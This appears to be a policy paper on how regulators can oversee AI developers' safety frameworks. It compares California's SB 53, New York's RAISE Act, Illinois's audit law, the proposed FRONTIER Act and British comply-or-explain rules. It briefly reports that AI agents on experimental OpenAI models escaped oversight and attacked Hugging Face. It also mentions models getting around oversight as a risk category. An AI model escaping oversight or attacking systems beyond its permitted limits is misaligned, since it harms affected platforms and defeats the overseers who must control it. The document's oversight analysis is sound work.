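# Between approval and self-certification: ways a regulator can oversee AI developers' safety frameworks

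## What lies between approval and self-certified publication

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research institute GovAI. Lawmakers then took up the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and reports that all nine call for developers to write a framework and publish it, at least in redacted form.

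That agreement leaves open what a public authority should do with the document afterwards. Under full approval, a framework has no legal effect, or a model may not be released, until a regulator approves. Under self-certified publication, the developer publishes its framework and vouches for it, and no authority reviews it.

Between these two designs, a law can list the topics that every framework must cover, or it can tell a developer to follow a stated standard or else publish its reasons for not doing so ("comply or explain"). A regulator can endorse a code of practice as one way of showing compliance. It can receive frameworks in confidence, or collect reports on individual models, as the European Commission's AI Office does. It can comment on a filing without any power to forbid, make the developer wait a fixed time before acting, or accept a plan on condition that the developer fixes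 named defects by a deadline.

### What a framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines a framework as a company's outline of how it manages risk, together with its justification for claiming that these practices keep risk at an acceptable level. The justification is harder to write than the outline, and harder for an outsider to check.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All describe measures against misuse of a released model. Eleven describe how the company protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Nine define in advance the levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, at which the developer must add protections or hold the model back.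 Eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both Californian and European requirements, is a fairly typical safety framework of about twenty pages. The harms it counts as severe include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It lists four dangers: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. For each except manipulation, it sorts models into three tiers. In the weapons category, a Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives novices with a basic technical background real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole process through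 laboratory equipment without human involvement. The remaining pages cover safeguards, incident response, security, outside experts and the procedure for changing the document. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable and whether a model has crossed a threshold. It describes the decision about thresholds as a "holistic judgment".

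Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, centers on a table that lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because it thinks the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others pressed ahead.

A threshold can have real consequences if a model can reach it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's model Astra was the first to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, an older document that OpenAI keeps alongside the one above. Meeting that threshold requires stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, though, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the same framework. A rewrite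 may well tighten a framework, but if no one else has to agree to the changes, the developer decides whether it does.

Companies also set different thresholds for the same danger, as METR's side-by-side quotations show. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "High" level covers meaningful help to someone of medium skill with a known weapon, or to an expert with a new one. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, though it also has lower thresholds that depend on how much help the model gives. The choice of baseline matters because a developer that compared its new model with the best models already on sale might find almost no added danger, however dangerous all of them were. There is no settled method for choosing a baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the lack of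 clear methods for defining acceptable risk, and for linking capabilities to it, as a limitation of current practice.

### Approval as Braithwaite described it

The fullest account of approval for documents that firms write themselves is much older than AI regulation. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) proposed the following arrangement for controlling corporate crime without either drafting detailed government rules for every business or trusting companies to behave.

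The government compels each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax, and it may not approve rules that fall below the legislature's minimum standards. Citizens' groups can comment before the agency decides. The company then polices itself through an internal inspection group, while government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough. If management overrules the group, the compliance director must tell the agency, and a director who fails to do so commits a crime. Breaking an approved rule is an offence, even though the company wrote it.

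Braithwaite argued for letting firms write and police the rules because of what they know. At one Australian plant of an American drug company, head office carried out unannounced inspections twice a year, usually with three inspectors who stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. But firms that are better able to regulate themselves are not always more willing to do so, so Braithwaite wanted the state to ratify the rules and punish breaches. He also thought that rules for a single firm could be precise, whereas general law tends to be vague. For example, a company can nearly always find an accountant to testify that its books are "true and fair", but it has a harder time explaining away a breach of its own written accounting rules.

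Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) restated the model in *Responsive Regulation*: firms write their own rules, and the state ratifies them and enforces them when private enforcement fails. They presented it as a middle path between self-regulation and government-written rules. For safety frameworks, the model is at the strict end of the range, because the developer writes the document in any case and a veto is about the most a regulator can add.

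Parts of the model already existed in 1982. American coal companies submitted plans for supporting mine roofs to a federal agency for approval. After a roof fell and killed a miner, a court sent an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to prison for sixty days for failing to follow an approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking rules of this kind.

Approving a framework is different from approving a model. A regulator could accept all of a developer's thresholds without ever examining the systems they apply to. Enforced self-regulation addresses this mostly through the internal inspectors and the audits of their work. A law that required only approval of the document would omit that part of the scheme.

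Anthropic does not regard publication as the best permanent arrangement. Its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate.

### Five questions that separate the designs

The arrangements between approval and self-certification are easy to confuse because many of them involve a developer sending a document to an official. The answers to five questions distinguish them.

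1. **Who decides the contents?** The developer may decide alone. A legislature may list the required topics, as California did in its law SB 53, or a code may set them out in more detail, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Under comply or explain, someone else writes the standard and the developer may still depart from it in public.
2. **Who reads the document?** Publication lets anybody read it and obliges nobody to. Confidential filing puts a fuller version before officials and keeps it from the researchers and journalists who might have spotted a flaw.
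3. **When do they read it?** They may read it before the framework takes effect, before a particular model goes on release, or only after something has gone wrong. A waiting period secures time for reading but does not ensure that anyone uses it.
4. **What may the reader say?** An official may have power only to ask questions and criticise. Under conditional acceptance the official can say "yes, provided that you repair this by March", and under full approval can simply say no.
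5. **What happens if the regulator is silent, or if the developer ignores it?** Under full approval, silence stops the developer. After a waiting period, silence lets the developer go ahead. Where the regulator can only comment, the developer may read the criticism and carry on.

Four terms help in comparing the results. *Scrutiny* is how much of the framework and its evidence someone examines, who does so, and how well. *Leverage* is what the regulator can do to make a developer change something it does not want to change. *Workload* is the staff time and expertise that a design demands of the regulator. The *default rule* is what the law provides if the regulator stays silent: the developer may go ahead, or it may not. (Ayres and Braithwaite use "regulatory default" in another sense, for backstop rules that bind a firm which has not written its own.)

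A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Braithwaite describes a scheme that required American oil companies to write plans for preventing spills. A company that departed from its plan faced civil penalties of $5,000 a day, which is considerable leverage. But the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only if a spill occurred. Until then an engineer's certificate was enough, so a company could have followed a poor plan for years before any official reviewed it.

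Frontier AI in the United States is the reverse case. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models before release. CAISI's scrutiny is close, but it is voluntary and covers the models rather than the frameworks. CSIS notes that when the federal government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used an export control directive.

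Workload is harder to estimate. Mine safety officials told Braithwaite that most plans took a couple of person-days to approve, while an innovative one could take up to thirty. At thirty days each, twelve AI frameworks would need 360 person-days, less than two years' work for one official. This is surely too low, because developers revise their frameworks often and a strict approval rule might require a fresh decision on each version. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A biological-weapons threshold may also be harder to judge than a mine roof.

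The default rule determines who is worse off when the regulator has too few staff. If frameworks take effect unless the regulator objects, weak ones take effect unread, but if they need its approval first, good ones are delayed along with the bad. Braithwaite cites figures for nuclear construction permits in 1973, when the Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months if only the applicant took part and 29 months if an outside party had full standing to intervene. AI developers sometimes replace their leading model in less than six months.

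### A test case

Suppose a developer, Acme, submits or publishes a framework with every required heading filled in. It names its risks, describes its tests, lists its safeguards and identifies the executives responsible. Although its biological-weapons threshold looks like those of other companies, Acme will treat a model as dangerous only if the model enables an untrained person, working alone, to create a pathogen deadlier than any known, and only if no expert, publication or other AI model could have given the same help. No foreseeable model would meet all of these conditions. The last condition also becomes harder to meet as competitors' models improve.

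The defect matters because the safeguards depend on the threshold. OpenAI would place a model that gives novices real help with a known biological threat in Tier 2. Acme could release such a model with no special protection and still comply fully with its own framework, so an official who prosecuted only departures from the framework would have no case.

A checklist may not catch the problem either. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and Acme has done so. The EU Code calls for at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, and an unreachable threshold always meets that condition. But the Code also calls for the tiers to be "appropriate", so an official could object that an unreachable one is not.

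Any oversight design can be judged by whether someone finds the weakness in Acme's framework, when they find it, and whether Acme then has to correct it. Under self-certified publication, an outside biologist might notice the problem with the threshold within a week or might never read the document, and Acme could ignore the complaint. Under full approval, the regulator could send the framework back before it took effect, provided that its staff understood the effect of the wording. Braithwaite wrote that many companies would slip provisions past an agency that did not grasp their full implications, because company lawyers would spend more time on the rules than any government employee could. He conceded that he had no satisfactory answer to this, except that firms also find ways around every other system of control.

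## Laws that set the minimum contents of a safety framework

A legislature can list the required contents of a safety framework in a statute and make each developer publish a framework that covers them, without giving any official the job of reading it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and a bill in Congress would have a federal official specify the details.

How much such a list achieves depends mostly on its wording. Under a *topic requirement*, the developer must address a subject, such as biological weapons, and a sentence or two might be enough. Under a *description requirement*, the developer must explain how it does something, such as how it tests whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. The test can be poor as long as the description is accurate. Under a *safety-level requirement*, the developer must achieve a result. For example, the law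 might forbid it to release a model that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen.

New York nearly required developers to meet a safety level. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Courts would have had to work out much of what "unreasonable risk" meant, because developers have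 no agreed method for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The amended act avoids this difficulty by setting no safety level. CSIS found a similar pattern among state bills generally, with the most demanding ones failing and modest ones that mirror existing industry practice becoming law.

### The ten required items

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI legislation, 2025).

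| Item | Kind of requirement | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards, and industry best practice | Description, but close to a topic requirement | Which standards to follow, and how far |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Description | Where each threshold lies and how to test for it |
| 3. Safeguards based on the results of those tests | Description | Which safeguards, and how strong |
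| 4. Review of tests and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Description | What counts as adequate |
| 5. Assessment by third parties | Description, but close to a topic requirement | Whom to invite, and how much to show them |
| 6. Updates to the framework | Description | What triggers an update |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Description | How much protection to provide |
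| 8. Critical safety incidents | Description | How to detect and handle them |
| 9. Internal governance | Description | Who is responsible, and with what powers |
| 10. Risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight | Description | How closely to monitor that use |

As written, all ten items require a description, but the verb "approaches" is weak. A developer that hardly uses outside evaluators could argue that it has described its approach to them by saying so. The items on outside evaluators and on standards would then require only a mention of the topic.

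None of the ten items requires a particular level of safety. In its findings, the legislature says that it aims to increase transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but SB 53 does not require them to do so.

New York's amended act lists the same ten items as California's law, in slightly stronger wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A court could reject a one-line entry for lack of detail, and "handles" seems to presuppose that the developer does something. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, keeps California's wording, at least in the Senate's version. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which looks closely at the tenth item, concludes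 that the California and New York laws leave developers "significant discretion" about what to report.

### Which companies, from when, and at what price

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to write a framework. A company that spends billions on training but has very little revenue would therefore not have to write one, however dangerous its models. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at universities.

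| Law | Start of the framework duty | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Only California's duty applies so far. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm also argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers of advanced models operate in all of them.

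In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The amounts are small for the companies concerned. In California, one violation would cost a developer that only just qualifies as large at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the biggest developers would lose a much smaller share. Publicity or the cost of a lawsuit may well matter more to these companies than the fine.

### What gives a framework legal force

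SB 53 requires a large developer to write, "implement" and "comply with" its framework, because a list of required headings would do little if the developer could publish a framework and then ignore it. Failure to comply is itself a violation, so the attorney general does not have to show that anyone suffered harm or relied on the developer's promise to follow the framework.

The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. It has a defence if it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable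 in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. New York and Illinois impose the same two duties. But the penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large developers, so a state would need some other law to fine a smaller one for misleading the public.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outside biologists run four weeks of tests before each release, but stops the tests after two weeks. The developer has broken its framework, whatever it says in public. If it then reports that it completed the tests, it has also made a false statement. But if the developer had promised only "appropriate expert testing", an attorney general would struggle to prove either violation.

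To enforce the law, an attorney general has to learn of violations, and SB 53 helps a little with this. When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the law forbids the company to retaliate. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that New York's act has no such protection.

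A developer can avoid the duty to comply by rewriting a promise before breaking it, provided that it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It is also somewhat unclear which document the duty covers. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate framework with SB 53 in mind and kept an older safety policy alongside it, and a company might argue that only the newer document binds it. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in.

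### The outside audit in Illinois

Illinois goes further in checking whether developers keep their promises. A large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation, and make recommendations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A developer that fails to commission an audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its framework.

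The Senate's version of the bill adds that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, but the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

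This is a serious change for the developer that cut its biology tests short, because someone with technical expertise and access to its internal records would look for that kind of failure every year. The audits would also require little work from the state's own staff. But the developer still chooses its auditor and pays the fee. And because the auditor measures compliance with the framework, a developer whose framework is vague can pass easily. An auditor would struggle, for example, to find a material deviation from OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about thresholds.

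### The FRONTIER Act: minimum contents by regulation

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It had not become law by November, when *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) listed it among proposed laws.

Section 4 of the U.S. House bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), requires much the same contents as the state laws but in a shorter list of nine items. It covers a developer's internal use of a model under the item on release decisions and has no separate item on applying safeguards. Developers would have to publish and follow a framework within a year of enactment, and an outside auditor would check their compliance every year, as in Illinois.

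Section 3 would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue regulations, within 180 days of enactment, that set minimum requirements for frameworks. The regulations would have to cover every item in section 4, and the Under Secretary would have to review the regulations at least once a year. In California, by contrast, the ten items can change only if the legislature amends the statute.

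An official with this power could set specific standards for topics a framework must cover. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds, and a regulation might specify the baseline for measuring them or the minimum length of a test. It is less clear whether a regulation could require a particular level of safety. The phrase "minimum requirements" is broad enough to include this, but a developer could argue in court that section 4 covers only "information relating to how" it does things. The workload would also be quite different from that of full approval, because the official would write one set of rules for all developers and would not have to rule on each framework.

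If the regulations came out on time, developers would have only about six months to write frameworks that meet them. The duty to publish would begin even if the official issued the regulations late, and developers would then have only the nine headings to guide them. An annual review is more frequent than most legislatures manage, but a developer may release several models between reviews.

The bill also differs from SB 53 in coverage and penalties. It would apply to a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, so it would also cover a well-funded laboratory with modest sales. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that departed from its framework for 90 days could therefore owe up to $90 million, and a court could order it to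 stop. The bill's ban on false statements is weaker than SB 53's because it covers only reports on individual models and only inaccuracies the developer knows about.

The bill sets one safety-level standard. Licensed verifiers would judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

### How detailed frameworks are, and should be

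Nobody appears to have published an item-by-item test of companies' frameworks against SB 53, although the law has applied for eleven months. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. These criteria measure the quality of risk management, not legal compliance, so a company could score badly on many of them and still describe its approach to all ten items California requires.

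Requiring the headings alone would probably change little at most companies, since most of those in METR's comparison already defined capability thresholds and described how they protect model weights. A company large enough for SB 53 to cover would have to fill any gap in its framework.

How much detail SB 53 requires in a safety framework is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

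That reasoning seems to favour fairly detailed frameworks, because an outsider cannot check a claim that names no test, trigger or responsible person. But a very detailed security plan would help a thief, and a framework that fixes every test in advance could commit a developer to methods that stop working on the next model. So detail is probably most useful in the parts that a court or an auditor could compare with what happened: what result triggers a safeguard, who decides, and what must happen before release.

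It is less clear who in California would make this choice. SB 53 does not assign anyone to review frameworks or give any agency the power to specify their contents. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to three definitions, and the Office of Emergency Services handles incident reports and confidential summaries. That leaves the legislature, which could amend the law, and the attorney general, who could sue over a framework that has too little detail to count as a description. New York is better placed because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the state's act and may consider further publication requirements.

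### Paper compliance or enforceable promises

Critics say that requiring frameworks to cover set headings mostly produces paperwork. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rated SB 53 against ten governance principles on a four-level scale and found only partial or vague alignment. It concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent", whereas the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

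A legal duty to comply with a safety framework turns a developer's statement of intent into an obligation, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove precise commitments. A developer that promises four weeks of testing risks a fine if it stops after two, but would risk very little if it had promised only "appropriate" testing.

California's dispute with OpenAI provides some evidence for both sides. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that the agents had escaped. Attorney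 General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

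A state can sue a developer over what the developer says about safety, but the title page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, which are much older than SB 53. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, calls that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The omission may be partly due to the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury.

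SB 53's duty to follow a framework applies even if nobody is hurt, and the attorney general does not have to prove that the public was deceived. If a framework promises that a person will watch every test of a dangerous model and be able to shut it down, for example, a single unwatched test is a violation. This is a real addition to older consumer law. But the duty works only where the developer has been precise, and the state laws do little to require precision, apart from New York's words "in detail".

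### Acme under each law

Acme's framework fills in every heading but sets a biological-weapons threshold that no foreseeable model would reach. Under SB 53, an attorney general could challenge the threshold by comparing it with the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes any weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. Acme counts only pathogens deadlier than any known. It also considers only an untrained person working alone, a limit that isn't in the statute. Finally, Acme ignores any help that another AI model could have given, although the statute excludes information only if it is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model.

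Acme would answer that the law requires it to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and that it has done so accurately. The wording probably supports Acme. Acme would be in more legal danger if it announced that its new model posed no catastrophic risk, which could be misleading under the statutory definition. A careful lawyer would have it say only that the model "did not reach our biological threshold", which is true.

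New York's office might require Acme to publish more about how it chose the threshold. That would make the flaw easier for outside biologists to spot but would not require Acme to fix it. In Illinois, an auditor would examine Acme's records and find that the company had applied its threshold as written. An expert auditor might well notice the problem, but the act requires a report only on compliance.

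Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could issue a regulation forbidding developers to discount help that other AI models already provide. Acme's threshold would then be unlawful, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the Under Secretary would have to foresee this tactic or learn of it in time for the next yearly review. The regulation would also need careful wording, because the bill defines the weapons risk partly by "assistance that is not publicly available". If the regulation used that phrase, Acme could argue that a rival's model on general sale makes the same assistance publicly available, and it could keep releasing models while a court decided.

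## Comply or explain

A binding minimum applies even to a developer with a good reason to do things differently. Under *comply or explain*, someone other than the developer still writes the standard, but a developer may depart from it as long as it publishes its reasons. For example, if a standard calls for four weeks of biological testing before each release, a developer could test for less time and publish an explanation.

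| Rule | Developer tests for four weeks | Developer tests for two weeks and publishes its reasons | Developer tests for two weeks and gives no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding minimum | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Comply or explain | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Voluntary code | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

Comply or explain combines a common standard with room for sensible exceptions if companies give real reasons and someone acts when the reasons are bad. Otherwise it is close to a voluntary code with extra paperwork. Britain has applied it to company boards for more than thirty years, which provides some evidence about which outcome to expect.

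### British boards and their reasons

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's history of the committee, investors were losing confidence in listed companies, particularly after the wallpaper group Coloroll and Polly Peck collapsed without any warning in their published accounts.

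The Cadbury Committee's *The Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) set out a Code of Best Practice for boards. The London Stock Exchange planned to require every listed company registered in the UK, as a continuing condition of its listing, to state whether it complied with the code and give reasons for any departure. Companies would have to make this statement but would not have to follow the code. According to *Cadbury Report*, a guide from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, many people regard the code as the first comply-or-explain governance code.

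In theory, investors would judge the reasons companies gave for not complying. Shareholders lose money when a company is badly run, and they can vote against its directors or sell their shares. The preamble to the Combined Code, which followed Cadbury's in 1998, stated that shareholders and others must evaluate what companies said.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) tracked compliance with eight provisions of the Combined Code at 245 large non-financial companies between the end of 1998 and the middle of 2004. One provision, for example, limited executive directors' notice periods to one year. Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4%, and the share of companies departing from at least one provision fell from more than 90% to 44%. Compliance rose most for two provisions that Cadbury's code had either lacked or set at a laxer level,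 which suggests that the Combined Code had some effect. The size of that effect is hard to know because the study has no comparison group of companies outside the rule.

The reasons companies gave for departing from the code were much less impressive. They gave no reason for 17% of their departures, although the code required one. The researchers counted a reason as good if it contained specific, verifiable facts about the company, whether or not it made business sense. GlaxoSmithKline passed this test in 2002 when it explained that it gave executive directors two years' notice partly to protect its intellectual property. Reuters failed in 1999, when its board said it had no senior independent director because it considered one "unnecessary at present". For most provisions, roughly two departures in ten came with a good reason, six with an unconvincing one and two with none.

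Most companies that departed from a provision repeated the same reason each year until they switched to full compliance. Companies that had complied and then stopped gave the worst explanations. Only one such company in the sample gave a specific reason other than a temporary event such as a chief executive's sudden resignation.

Investors seem to have given little attention to companies' compliance or explanations, although doing so would have been profitable. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned about 5% a year more than shares in companies that gave generic reasons or none. The gap exceeded 12% after the researchers adjusted for company size and valuation, but they did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. The supermarket chain Morrison had no non-executive directors and departed from six of the eight provisions, giving poor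 reasons or none. Shareholders apparently raised no objection while the business did well. In 2004, Morrison bought its rival Safeway and issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Its shares fell nearly 40% behind the main index over the next year, and shareholders then pressed it into appointing independent directors.

Later evidence shows high compliance but shows little about the reasons. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports the Financial Reporting Council's chairman as saying that 94% of companies met all, or all but one or two, of the code's provisions in 2014. The council nevertheless announced that it would scrutinise companies' explanations. In the council's *Comply or Explain*, a volume for the code's twentieth anniversary, the London Stock Exchange Group credits the approach with strong and effective governance, though the Exchange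 is not a neutral judge of its own listing rules.

A former supporter from the investment industry argues in the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity* that the rule has outlived its usefulness. Index funds own shares in thousands of companies and have few people to discuss governance with them. A company that departs from any of the 41 provisions in the 2024 code risks criticism however good its reasons, so it has little incentive to depart from one. Arcot and colleagues described indifference rather than criticism, but in both accounts hardly anyone weighs the explanation. The British rule seems to have worked mainly by pushing companies to comply.

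### From boards to safety frameworks

Pressure to comply might be welcome in AI safety. The Financial Reporting Council's chairman argued that a standard companies may depart from, if they explain why, can be more demanding than a hard rule because it does not have to suit every company. This is attractive for AI, where testing methods may change with each model. In a post about its SB 53 framework, Anthropic called for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can adapt as best practices emerge, and comply or explain could fit that description.

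The argument for using it on safety frameworks has three premises:

1. A sound standard exists.
2. Outsiders can check a developer's reasons for departing from it.
3. Some reader has both the motive and the power to respond when the reasons are bad.

### Is there a sound standard?

SB 53 leaves the choice of standards and methods to the company (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A comply-or-explain rule would go further by naming a standard and requiring the developer to list each departure from it. Whoever wrote that standard would have no agreed method for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

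A comply-or-explain standard only has to be a sensible default, because a developer with a better method can use that instead and explain why. Some parts of a framework are probably ready for such a standard. For example, Anthropic's current policy recommends that the whole industry adopt RAND Security Level 4, which would protect model weights against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic commits itself only to the lower level of protection it already has in place, and explains why. This resembles a comply-or-explain statement, except that Anthropic also set the standard.

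Capability thresholds are hard to write into a comply-or-explain standard. A standard that required only "appropriate" thresholds would be useless, because every developer would report that it complied. A precise threshold would force developers that departed from it to give real explanations, but whoever wrote the standard would have to choose a baseline that experts still dispute.

### Can anyone check the reasons?

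Outsiders can easily check some of the reasons companies give for not complying. When the British company BBA said it had delayed naming a senior independent director because three new directors had joined within a year, anyone could look up the appointments. Arcot and Bruno checked such claims where they could and found some inaccurate.

Many of the reasons an AI developer gives would depend on evidence that only the developer holds. If it shortens a biology test because "earlier results made further testing unnecessary", a reader would need those results to judge the explanation, and the developer may have redacted them for security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.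 Even *Trust but Verify*, which is much more favourable to the law, says that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

SB 53's ban on materially false statements would help stop developers from inventing reasons, but not from giving empty ones. The statement "the board considers this arrangement appropriate" is true if the board holds that view, even if it gives no reason for it.

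An outside auditor with access to the records could do more. As in Illinois, the annual auditor under the FRONTIER Act would have to explain any material deviation from a developer's framework. The deviation would still be a violation however good the rationale, so this is not comply or explain. A legislature that wanted comply or explain could have the same auditor check developers' reasons for departing from an outside standard.

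### Who would respond to a bad reason?

The argument for comply or explain is weakest where it relies on shareholders to enforce a safety standard. Rules about boards protect shareholders from the company's managers, so shareholders have a direct interest in enforcing them. Shareholders pay for a safety standard, but it mostly protects other people. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would own no shares in the developer, and its shareholders could lose no more than the value of their investment.

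Investors have some reason to care about safety, since a disaster could bring lawsuits or a ban. But they might welcome a departure from the standard if it meant an earlier release. British investors neglected explanations even when their own money was at stake, so investors in AI companies seem unlikely to read them more carefully to protect other people.

Other readers have a motive to challenge a developer's bad reason for not complying, but not much power over the developer. Researchers can criticise the reason, and journalists can publicise it. Large customers and senior employees have more power because the developer needs their money or their work, but safety is only one of the things they want from it.

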